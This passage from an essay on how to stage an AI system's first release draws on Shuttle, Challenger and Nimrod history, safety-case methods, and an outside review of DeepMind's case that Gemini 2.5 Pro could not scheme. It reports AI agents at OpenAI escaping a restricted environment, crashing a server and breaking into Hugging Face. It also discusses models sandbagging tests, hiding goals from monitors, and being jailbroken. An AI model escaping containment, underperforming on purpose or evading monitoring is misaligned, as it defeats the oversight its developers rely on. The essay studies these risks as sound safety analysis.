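NASA first flew its Mercury, Gemini and Apollo spacecraft without people, but John Young and Robert Crippen were on board the Space Shuttle Columbia for the programme's first orbital flight on April 12, 1981. Dethloff explains in *The Space Shuttle's First Flight* that engineers had built the guidance and control systems for human pilots, so a flight without a crew would not truly have tested them.

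This reason is weaker than it sounds, because the smaller test was hard to run only as a result of how NASA had chosen to build the Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that computers already controlled the whole climb to orbit and most of the descent. They could have landed the craft too, except for lowering the wheels, which the designers had deliberately left to the pilot. He thought a fully automatic landing would probably be less safe than a piloted one, but the added risk matters much less when nobody is on board. In 1988 the Soviet Union flew its similar shuttle, Buran, to orbit and back without a crew.

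NASA relied on partial tests instead. In 1977, it released a shuttle from the back of a Boeing 747 five times and let it glide to a landing. In *The Space Shuttle*, the programme's manager, Thompson (1984), recalled that these flights exposed faults in the control system, which engineers fixed before the first orbital flight. Engineers also fired the main engines more than 650 times, and crews practised in simulators. NASA considered a short first flight in which the crew would turn back soon after launch, but Young objected that this smaller step was more dangerous than going to orbit.

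The partial tests could not show how the parts would behave together. Nobody had lit the two solid-fuel boosters under a complete Shuttle before. When they ignited, they sent a pressure wave up the vehicle. NASA lists 16 heat-protection tiles lost and 148 damaged on the flight. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*, the wave also pushed a control flap past the point where engineers expected damage, though nobody knew this at the time. The crew landed safely two days later. Decades later, in *Shuttle Test Pilot Bob Crippen's Advice for NASA's Commercial Crews*, Crippen called it "a good thing" that newer spacecraft would fly empty first.

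### What NASA believed about the risk

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, and Feynman doubted that even great care could reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000.

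After 30 years of Space Shuttle flights, NASA estimated how risky the early ones had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the estimated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. The space-history site collectSPACE reported slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of flights 10 to 25, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger.

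| Estimate | Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Wiggins, an early analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 98% to 99.8% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 79% |
| Weatherwax, another early analysis | 1 in 35 | 50% |
| NASA in hindsight, as given by Benjamin and colleagues | 1 in 12 | 12% |
| NASA in hindsight, as given by collectSPACE | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 7% |

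The last column suggests that NASA was lucky or that the hindsight estimates are somewhat too high. It also shows how little the 24 safe flights had proved, since by the rule of three they could not exclude a risk of 1 in 8 per flight.

The early flights also did little to make the Shuttle safer. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after accidents had made those causes obvious. There had been warnings, such as hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights. The design allowed for no erosion, but officials wrote of a "safety factor of three" because the damage went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail. Feynman replied that erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and that surviving the first shot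 in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. Fermi had stopped to check whether each reading matched his prediction, but NASA kept flying even though the erosion contradicted its own.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a general rule about the dangers that engineers miss before a first use. In their data, mostly from spaceflight, these dangers commonly added four or five times as much risk as the known ones. For the early Soyuz rockets, which Soviet engineers built in a great hurry, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. The American Delta rocket had almost no hidden risk at the start. Engineers had developed it from an earlier rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

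Delta is about the best evidence in this section for releasing a weaker version first. A developer whose system has no predecessor like Delta's Thor could at least allow for the dangers it has missed. If the limit for a release is 1 in 50,000 and the total risk is five times the known risk, the known risk must be no more than 1 in 250,000. Nobody knows whether the ratio of total to known risk for rockets applies to AI, but a developer that counts only the dangers it has listed assumes a ratio of one, which seems much less likely.

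### What makes a small step informative

The Chicago team could learn from each step because they could measure how far they had gone, predict the result, observe it within minutes and stop. The other cases lacked at least one of these conditions.

| | Drug trial since 2006 | Chicago Pile-1 | First Shuttle flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable dose | Milligrams per kilogram | Length of rod left in the pile | None, since the craft had to go all the way to orbit |
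| Prediction for each step | Expected effect on the target | The level at which the count would settle | Good for single parts, poor for the whole |
| Harm that shows quickly | Often in hours, sometimes in days | In minutes | Some damage unknown until after landing |
| Way to stop | No more doses, but the drug stays in the body | Several rods and a cadmium solution | Ejection seats, for part of the flight |

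An AI developer can make a prediction for each step, such as 20 flagged actions in the next 10,000 sessions. If the forecast is right and the flags are independent, there is only about a 2% chance of 30 or more, so 30 flags would be a reason to stop and find out why, even if none of the actions did any harm. Ten or fewer would be at least as surprising, and might mean that the monitoring had broken or that the model had learned to avoid it. Fermi could also use his formula to calculate how far he was from the dangerous point, whereas a developer whose forecasts keep coming true knows only that nothing has changed so far.

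It is harder to see harm soon enough to decide on the next step. A deleted database would be noticed at once and a wave of fraud within weeks, but a plot to make a biological weapon might take 18 months. If each increase in access had to wait that long, ten increases would take 15 years. It is more practical to watch for early signs, as doctors now monitor cytokine levels rather than wait for organs to fail. For misuse, the early sign is an attempt, which filters can detect the same day. But a model with hidden goals, unlike a drug, might deliberately give no sign until the steps were over.

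Cutting off access to an AI system is more like ending a drug trial than dropping a control rod into the Chicago reactor, because it prevents further use but does not undo the effects of earlier use. The system also has to be stopped before it does the harm. OpenAI took more than two and a half hours to stop its agent in September, which would have been far too slow for the reactor.

### Fewer users or a smaller dose

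The number of users seems like the natural equivalent of a drug's dose for an AI system, since a developer can count users and add them gradually. Limiting the number of users works well against misuse. In the earlier example, four groups a year would seriously try to use the system for a mass attack. If they are hidden among 100 million users, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes one of them is about 1 in 500,000, and vetting the users should reduce it further. A smaller group also encounters fewer random faults, just as 50 employees would encounter fewer than 2,000 employees would.

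But having fewer users does not reduce what the system can do in a single session. A model that can break into a hospital's network can do it from one account, and if it would take any such opportunity, it needs only one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, when they had no outside users. Limiting users is like giving TGN1412 to one man first, because he still gets the full dose. An AI system may also harm people who aren't taking part.

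A smaller dose would have to mean less power for the system itself, such as less computing time for each task, no internet access, read-only access to files, or shorter periods of unsupervised work. The last seems a fairly good measure. OpenAI's long-running model needed about an hour to escape its restricted environment, so a ten-minute limit might well have prevented it.

A ten-minute limit would also have hidden the problem. Good behavior in the first ten minutes is little evidence of how a model will behave in the second hour, just as a drug that is harmless at a thousandth of the dose may not be harmless at a tenth. The developer has to raise the limit to find out, and it should do so in steps small enough that the first bad result is a mild one. If it doubled the limit each time, the third step would raise it to 80 minutes, past the one-hour mark. At that stage the developer could still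 keep the system away from the internet and anything valuable, so that an escape attempt would be more likely to be recorded in a log than to reach a public website.

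## Writing and attacking the safety case

A developer needs a reason to think that even a small first step is safe enough. Test results, forecasts and staff reports provide one only when somebody explains how they bear on the decision, and a safety case is that explanation in writing. British industries developed the practice in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

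### From the top claim to the evidence

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The writer has to define each part of that claim, including which pump it covers, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. Here it means that every known hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The known hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection, so the writer makes a sub-claim about each. The writer then divides these sub-claims further until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly.

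A test report supports a sub-claim only if there is reason to think the test resembles real use. Most disputes about safety cases concern such reasons, which writers often leave out because they seem obvious.

Hawkins distinguishes two ways of challenging a claim. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the pump giving an overdose. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the fact that engineers tested the pump only at room temperature. Evaluation awareness is an undercutting challenge because it weakens every clean test result as evidence that a model is safe, without showing that the model is dangerous. The writer should record each doubt beside the claim it threatens, with an answer or an estimate of the remaining risk.

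*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI. The developer describes the whole system, including the software and staff around the model, and the setting in which people will use it. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the weights leaving its servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will follow the terms of service. It then divides the system into parts, argues that no part alone is likely to cause a listed outcome, and considers what the parts could do together. The argument covers a fixed period, and the developer must do a new assessment to extend it. The paper's example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe in that period is 0.1%, which is 50 times the limit of 1 in 50,000 worked out earlier for one release.

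### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. They use the comparison to explain four kinds of argument that a system is safe. The diamond's owner could feel safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a trusted security chief says the diamond is secure (deference).

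An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even if it tries. Testers list the ways in which users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe, then design harmless stand-in tasks that require the same abilities. They train the system on examples of people completing these tasks, in case it has an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. If it still fails, the developer argues that it could not do the harmful tasks either. The developer also has to argue that the training would have revealed the ability, that the system will not acquire it during use, and that the testers are about as inventive as real attackers. Testers will miss some strategies, so Clymer and colleagues want the system to fail even much easier versions of the dangerous task, as a margin of safety.

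In a safeguards argument, which Clymer and colleagues call control, the developer accepts that the system could do serious harm if unrestrained but claims that the measures around it will prevent this.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably will not. The developer has to account for rare inputs that no test included and for differences between test conditions and real use. A track record helps most with these two problems, so a first release, which has none, is much harder to defend on them. The lack of a track record matters less for hidden goals, which a track record could not rule out anyway. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling them out will probably require fundamental research advances.

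A developer can also rely on AI advisers that judge whether another system is safe. It would have to show that the advisers are honest and judge safety at least as well as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that AI systems fell far short of this, and expected developers to need such advisers only once systems became too complex for people to assess. An adviser would normally earn trust through a record of correct judgements. A newcomer could consult another company's released model, but that model would probably be weaker than the system it was judging. The newcomer could also test an adviser on older systems with known faults, though the adviser may have read about them during training.

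| Argument | Evidence that usually comes from earlier releases | What remains on a first release |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Some: how much users improve a model's abilities after release, and which routes attackers try | The ability tests themselves, with a wider margin |
| Safeguards | Much: how often safeguards fail against real users | Hired attackers, security reviews and a restricted setting |
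| Trustworthiness | Most: behaviour in real use of models trained the same way | Tests, staff use and study of the model's internal workings |
| AI advisers | Nearly all: a record of correct judgements | Trials on older systems with known faults |

Inability and trustworthiness are easy to confuse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument from a model's intrinsic limits that combines two claims: that the system cannot cause serious harm, however people modify or use it, and that training makes it refuse forbidden requests. But a model that refuses may still be capable of complying, and somebody with the weights may be able to train the refusal away. A developer that has shown only refusals should therefore not claim inability. This matters especially for a first release, because the inability argument holds up best without a track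 record, so developers have a strong incentive to overstate it.

### Why inability arguments fail when they are needed most

Clymer and colleagues rated the tests behind inability arguments as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can provide, but weak on how well they extend to more capable systems. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as surviving and making money on the internet without help.

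An example with invented numbers shows when a developer can no longer argue that its system is too weak to be dangerous. Suppose a dangerous project would take an expert 1,000 hours, and the developer measures ability by the longest task its system can complete. It expects users to find tools and prompts that make the system four times as capable after release. A system that can complete one-hour tasks would then reach four-hour tasks, which is 250 times short of the dangerous project. A system that can complete 250-hour tasks has no margin left, even though it fails the full project in every test. A newcomer that cannot tell whether users will improve its system by a factor of 4 or 20 has to assume 20, so it must give up the argument at 50 hours.

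The decision about the one-hour system is easy, and little depends on it. A system that works alone for 250 hours could do a large share of professional work, so its developer has a strong reason to release it, but the simplest safety argument no longer holds for it.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on safeguards, then on trustworthiness and finally on AI advisers. A developer that uses capability staging can justify its early releases mainly by inability, which requires little track record, and those releases produce some of the track record required for the later arguments. A developer that releases a powerful system first has to start with the later arguments, without a track record to support them. This is probably the best argument for capability staging that safety cases provide, though it depends on how much of the evidence from weak systems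 applies to strong ones.

### A small case for an imagined first release

Suppose a developer with no earlier products has built a system that designs drugs. The developer wants to let 50 vetted researchers use the system for 30 days, in a workspace on the developer's own servers with no internet access. The top claim is that this trial has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, as California's AI law defines the term. The developer makes four sub-claims and estimates the chance that each is false.

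| Sub-claim | Best available evidence | Main doubt | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability:** the system cannot supply what an attacker would need to make a mass-casualty weapon | Trials with biology graduates, and stand-in tasks that the system fails even after training on them | Skilled users may get more out of it than the testers did | 5% |
| **Access:** nobody planning such an attack will get dangerous help from the system, as a user or by theft | Checks on the 50 users, hired attackers and an outside security review | Somebody could steal the weights | 1 in 10,000 |
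| **Conduct:** the system will not try to cause serious harm itself | Behaviour tests, staff use and study of its internal workings | It may have recognised the tests | 2% |
| **Containment:** if the system does try, it cannot affect anything outside the workspace | 6,000 realistic trials without a failure | It may not have tried its hardest in the trials | 1 in 2,000 |

A catastrophe through misuse requires the ability and access claims both to be false. A catastrophe that the system causes by itself requires the conduct and containment claims both to be false. If the developer assumes the worst whenever both claims in a pair are false, and treats the two misuse claims as independent, the total risk is

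0.05 × 1/10,000 + 0.02 × 1/2,000 = 0.000015,

or about 1 in 67,000, which is just within the limit.

If the developer trains a better version, the ability claim will probably fail first, because much of the knowledge that helps someone design a medicine also helps someone design a poison. Once that claim is false, the 5% becomes 100%, and the total risk rises to 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000. This is more than five times the limit, even though the other three claims are as good as before. To get back within the limit, the developer would have to reduce the chance of dangerous access to 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its current estimate.

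The containment claim would probably weaken next, since a more capable system is likely to be better at finding gaps. The developer would then depend mostly on the conduct claim, for which it has the weakest evidence. In the earlier example, fourteen days of staff use without a serious failure could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 190,000 sessions. If each researcher ran 20 sessions a day, the trial would include 30,000 sessions, so the chance of at least one serious failure could still be about 15%. Such a failure would probably do little harm in a sealed workspace, but the developer could not rely on the harm being small outside it.

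The percentages are judgements, and a developer under pressure could easily choose 1% instead of 5%. The calculation still shows which claims the conclusion depends on and how much more certain each would have to be. But it leaves out the chance that the whole argument is flawed, which the formula used for particle colliders includes.

### Google DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much more detailed inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need to be as good at stealth, or avoiding detection, as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it was and how its developers had set it up.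 They tested stealth in five ways and situational awareness in eleven, and concluded that the model lacked the necessary combination.

This is an attractive argument for a first release. The developer does not have to prove that the model has good goals, and showing that it is weak in either ability is enough. The tests also do not depend on an earlier model, and Google DeepMind made them public, so a newcomer could run them.

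*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes an outside assessment on which six people each spent about a day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. They checked the scope and logic of the argument, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, and weighed the test evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

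The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but they had trouble working out what it covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so they used their own definition, with thresholds such as losses above $1 billion. The case applied to internal deployment, which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which can make a model much more capable.

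The reviewers' best objection was to the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had supported this claim by arguing that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. But errors have caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and led to estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

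Of the two losses, only CrowdStrike's reaches the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The incidents show that a single accepted change can be enough to cause harm on that scale, which makes exceptional stealth look less necessary. But both were accidents, so they do not show that a model could cause such harm deliberately without anyone noticing its intentions.

The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was doing badly on purpose. The company had listed several doubts about its own argument, but had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers also asked how long the conclusion would hold, because developers are trying to improve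 situational awareness, which makes a product more useful.

The reviewers could not determine whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is somewhat harsh if it was research, and they acknowledged that its gaps reflected the state of the field. The uncertainty is itself a problem, because outsiders who cannot tell which decision a safety case supported also cannot tell whether a weakness in it should have changed that decision.

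A follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), reused Google DeepMind's case for an imaginary robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Many of the doubts would have been fatal if the company had relied on inability alone, so the researchers also developed an argument about oversight of the code. They also warned that AI can now write a safety case that looks coherent but that nobody at the company understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict the effects of changing it, and challenge it. The researchers have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

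### Nimrod and paper safety

On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed not long before had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that this document had missed the key dangers. His later paper, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the original manufacturers without involving the crews and engineers who used the aircraft. Officials signed off the document during a PowerPoint presentation, although about 40% of the risks in it were still unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

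Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A track record can therefore do harm if people stop looking for problems because of it. The developer of a first release has no record of real use to rely on, but it could make the same mistake after six quiet weeks of staff use.

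In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn that safety cases for AI could become similar paper exercises. In older industries, a safety case runs from the first design decisions until the system is retired. Most proposals for AI start with a finished model and rely on tests to reveal anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. They suggest that AI developers also record decisions such as removing material about weapons from the training data, and explain how each one reduces a particular risk.

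This advice suits a first release, because a newcomer can document its choices even if it has no users. But these records are weaker evidence for an AI system than for an engine, because engineers know fairly well how a blade's thickness affects its strength, while AI developers have no comparable theory of how training data affects behaviour. OpenAI's proposal to require structured safety documentation before a training run continues would at least make developers start writing earlier.

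### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more basic objection in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. Leveson argued that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. If their goal is to prove safety, they will notice the evidence for it and explain away the rest. Leveson recommended building safety in from the beginning and not certifying systems on the basis of arguments for their safety. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports a later talk in which Leveson called it futile to use hazard analysis to prove a system safe.

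Confirmation bias in safety cases seems real, and defenders of safety cases mostly accept that. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. But Leveson overstated the lesson of the Nimrod accident by saying that the investigation blamed it primarily on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave, who led the investigation, listed seven factors, beginning with poor design in the 1960s, and still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

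Peter Wilkinson, who formerly regulated offshore oil platforms in Britain, responded to Leveson's 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias and said that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason. He also agreed that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe, but replied that detailed rules face the same difficulty, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. Challenges from regulators work well against bias in safety cases for oil platforms, but less well for AI, where few regulators have the staff or powers to challenge developers this way.

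There is also little evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on the method, reviewed the research in *Safety Cases* (2020) and called the evidence for its value poor. Evidence is hard to gather because major accidents are rare and few companies publish their cases or let researchers compare alternatives. A developer should therefore not treat having a safety case as evidence of safety.

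### Challenging and updating the case

Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the decision-makers read it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Having capable people whose job is to show that the release is a mistake probably matters more than what their document is called.

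Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a safety case has a 1 in 5 chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that each independent team of reviewers would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If one team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%. A second clean review lowers it to about 1%, and a third to about 1 in 500, the highest chance that the 1 in 50,000 limit allowed in the earlier example. Three reviews on the scale of the DeepMind one would take about a year of one person's work, which is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing. But the calculation assumes that the teams miss different things. If they all read the same documents and trust the same tests, the second and third reviews add much less.

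Reviewers can find only what is in the documents, so the writer should also record evidence against the case. Hawkins recommends stopping after each new layer of claims to look for reasons they might be false, before adding more detail. This is better than collecting objections at the end, when the developer has already announced a date and a serious doubt is harder to act on. A reader should be suspicious of a finished case with few recorded doubts, because every AI system in use has given its developers some reason for concern.

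The safety case also has to change as evidence comes in. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking the case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence contradicts it. Updating is especially important for a first release, because the first day of outside use provides a kind of evidence that the writer did not have before. The writer can prepare by recording beside each sub-claim what would show it to be false. In the drug-design trial, a researcher might get the system to complete a stand-in task that it had failed in every test. The ability claim would then be in serious doubt, and if the claim proved false, the estimated risk would be more than five times the limit, even if nobody had been harmed.

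## Who decides, and by what procedure

A doubt recorded in a safety case helps only if somebody who can stop the release hears about it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers correctly warned that launching could be unsafe, but the officials with the final say never heard about the warning.

### The Challenger decision

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, spoke by telephone with NASA managers. The engineers expected the boosters' rubber seals to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, the seals had been at 53°F, and hot gas had got past one of them. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

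NASA had already postponed the launch several times. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, disputed the data and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately and did so for about thirty minutes. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

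Contractors normally had to show NASA that the shuttle was ready to fly. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that, the night before the launch, the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not ready. They couldn't, because nobody had ever launched a shuttle in such cold. There is nearly always little evidence before a first use, so the decision depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. Suppose one company releases a system only after showing that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000, and another holds a system back only if somebody shows that a catastrophe is more likely than not. The two companies would make opposite decisions about any system whose risk lies between those figures, which is probably true of most disputed first releases.

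The engineers also presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, the effect of temperature looked weak. The undamaged flights made it much clearer. Before Challenger, engineers had been able to inspect the boosters from 23 flights. All four flights below 65°F had seal damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

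7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. That doesn't prove that a launch at 29°F would fail, but it would have been ample reason to wait for a warmer afternoon.

Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. The commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching.

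### From limits to published reasons

Risk-management standards generally set limits on acceptable risk first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they identify or analyse particular risks. For a first release, that order leads to a procedure like the following.

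| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the limits and stop rules before any results are known | Changing the standard to fit the finished system |
| 2. Gather evidence according to a written plan | Repeating or dropping tests until the results look good |
| 3. Have a separate team argue against release | Noticing only the evidence in favour |
| 4. Obtain outside review | Blind spots and incentives that everyone in the company shares |
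| 5. Record dissent and pass it on unedited | Objections that never reach the decision-maker |
| 6. Decide, with refusal as the default | Making the doubters prove danger |
| 7. Publish the reasons | Relaxing the standard later without anyone noticing |

A stop rule is a condition, written down before release, that forces the developer to cut access or withdraw the release. One confirmed escape from a restricted workspace might be such a condition. The developer may have good reason to change a limit or a stop rule later, but it should publish the old and new versions together, and someone other than the launch managers should approve the change.

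The plan for gathering evidence has to cover retests. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer tests it ten times, making small changes between tests that fix nothing, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The decision-maker should therefore see all ten results.

The team that argues against release needs full access to the system, enough time, and a manager who is not responsible for the launch. In a company of thirty people who all own shares, nobody is independent of the launch, so a small newcomer would have to hire the team from outside.

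Outside reviewers can also find problems that an experienced developer has missed. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's hacking abilities. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works for a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreaks before the public release. OpenAI had been running safeguards on public products for years, so a newcomer should expect reviewers to find at least as much.

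Dissenters should write their own objections and say what evidence would change their minds. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but the approval Thiokol sent to NASA left this limit out. One named person should then decide and answer each objection in writing. When the developer publishes its reasons, it can leave out details that would help an attacker and still give the limits, the main doubts and its answers to them.

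### Anthropic's and OpenAI's decision bodies

At Anthropic, the main decisions under the scaling policy are made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He knew the models well but had little independence from the company. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. The trust has only indirect power over any one release. It could appoint directors who would replace the chief executive, but that would probably take longer than a launch.

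At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. But the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can require further safeguards or halt a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions.

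The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified about its work in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions or requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions without a formal request, and that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders do not know which models he meant or what worried the committee, but his testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release.

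Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do much more. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff to help them oversee the company. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the company's. OpenAI agreed to appoint a second such director within a year of its October 2025 restructuring, but had not done so when the group reported in September.

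The committee's clearest power is over releases, but OpenAI made some of its most serious decisions in 2026 before the release stage. On June 27, the company's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to an internal hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

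A new AI company has no release committee unless its founders create one. They should do so well before they have a system to release, because if they choose the members while a launch is waiting, they can pick people who favour it. The committee's powers should also cover training the system and its use by staff.

### Whether Anthropic's deadlines applied to Mythos

Anthropic's policy has rules for models that only staff are using, and Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of whether those rules constrain the company. Version 3.0 of the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its last Risk Report. The discussion was due when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in use by staff posed "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. Staff began using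 Mythos on February 24, and Anthropic published the discussion 42 days later, on April 7.

The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably missed the first deadline. By April 7, many of the large companies among Anthropic's launch partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. Anthropic's system card applied the public-deployment rule to the April release, even though only selected organisations got access. The post suggests that if their access counted as public deployment, the launch partners' earlier access should have counted too.

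One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use a model, and they could not use this one. On this view, the paragraph in the system card may have been left over from an earlier card or launch plan. That reading is reasonable, but it would leave the policy with one rule for staff use, another for general release, and none specifically for the partners.

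The post is less definite about the second deadline. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment in Mythos "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether such an increase is significant. Even if it is, the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model qualified, and the policy gave no deadline for doing so. If Anthropic made that determination after March 8, or never made it, April 7 was not late. Anthropic also changed the wording of the rule on April 2.

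The complaint about the launch partners seems fairly strong, but outsiders cannot settle the one about staff use. The staff-use rule is therefore weak, because a company can postpone the deadline by postponing its own judgement. A deadline that ran from the first day of staff use would be much easier to enforce, as would a rule for outside access that applied to the first outside user. According to the post, the late discussion probably did not matter much for catastrophic risk and is mainly a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist.

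Neither deadline works for a developer that has to write its first Risk Report. Such a developer would need a rule that the report must be written before staff start using the system.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

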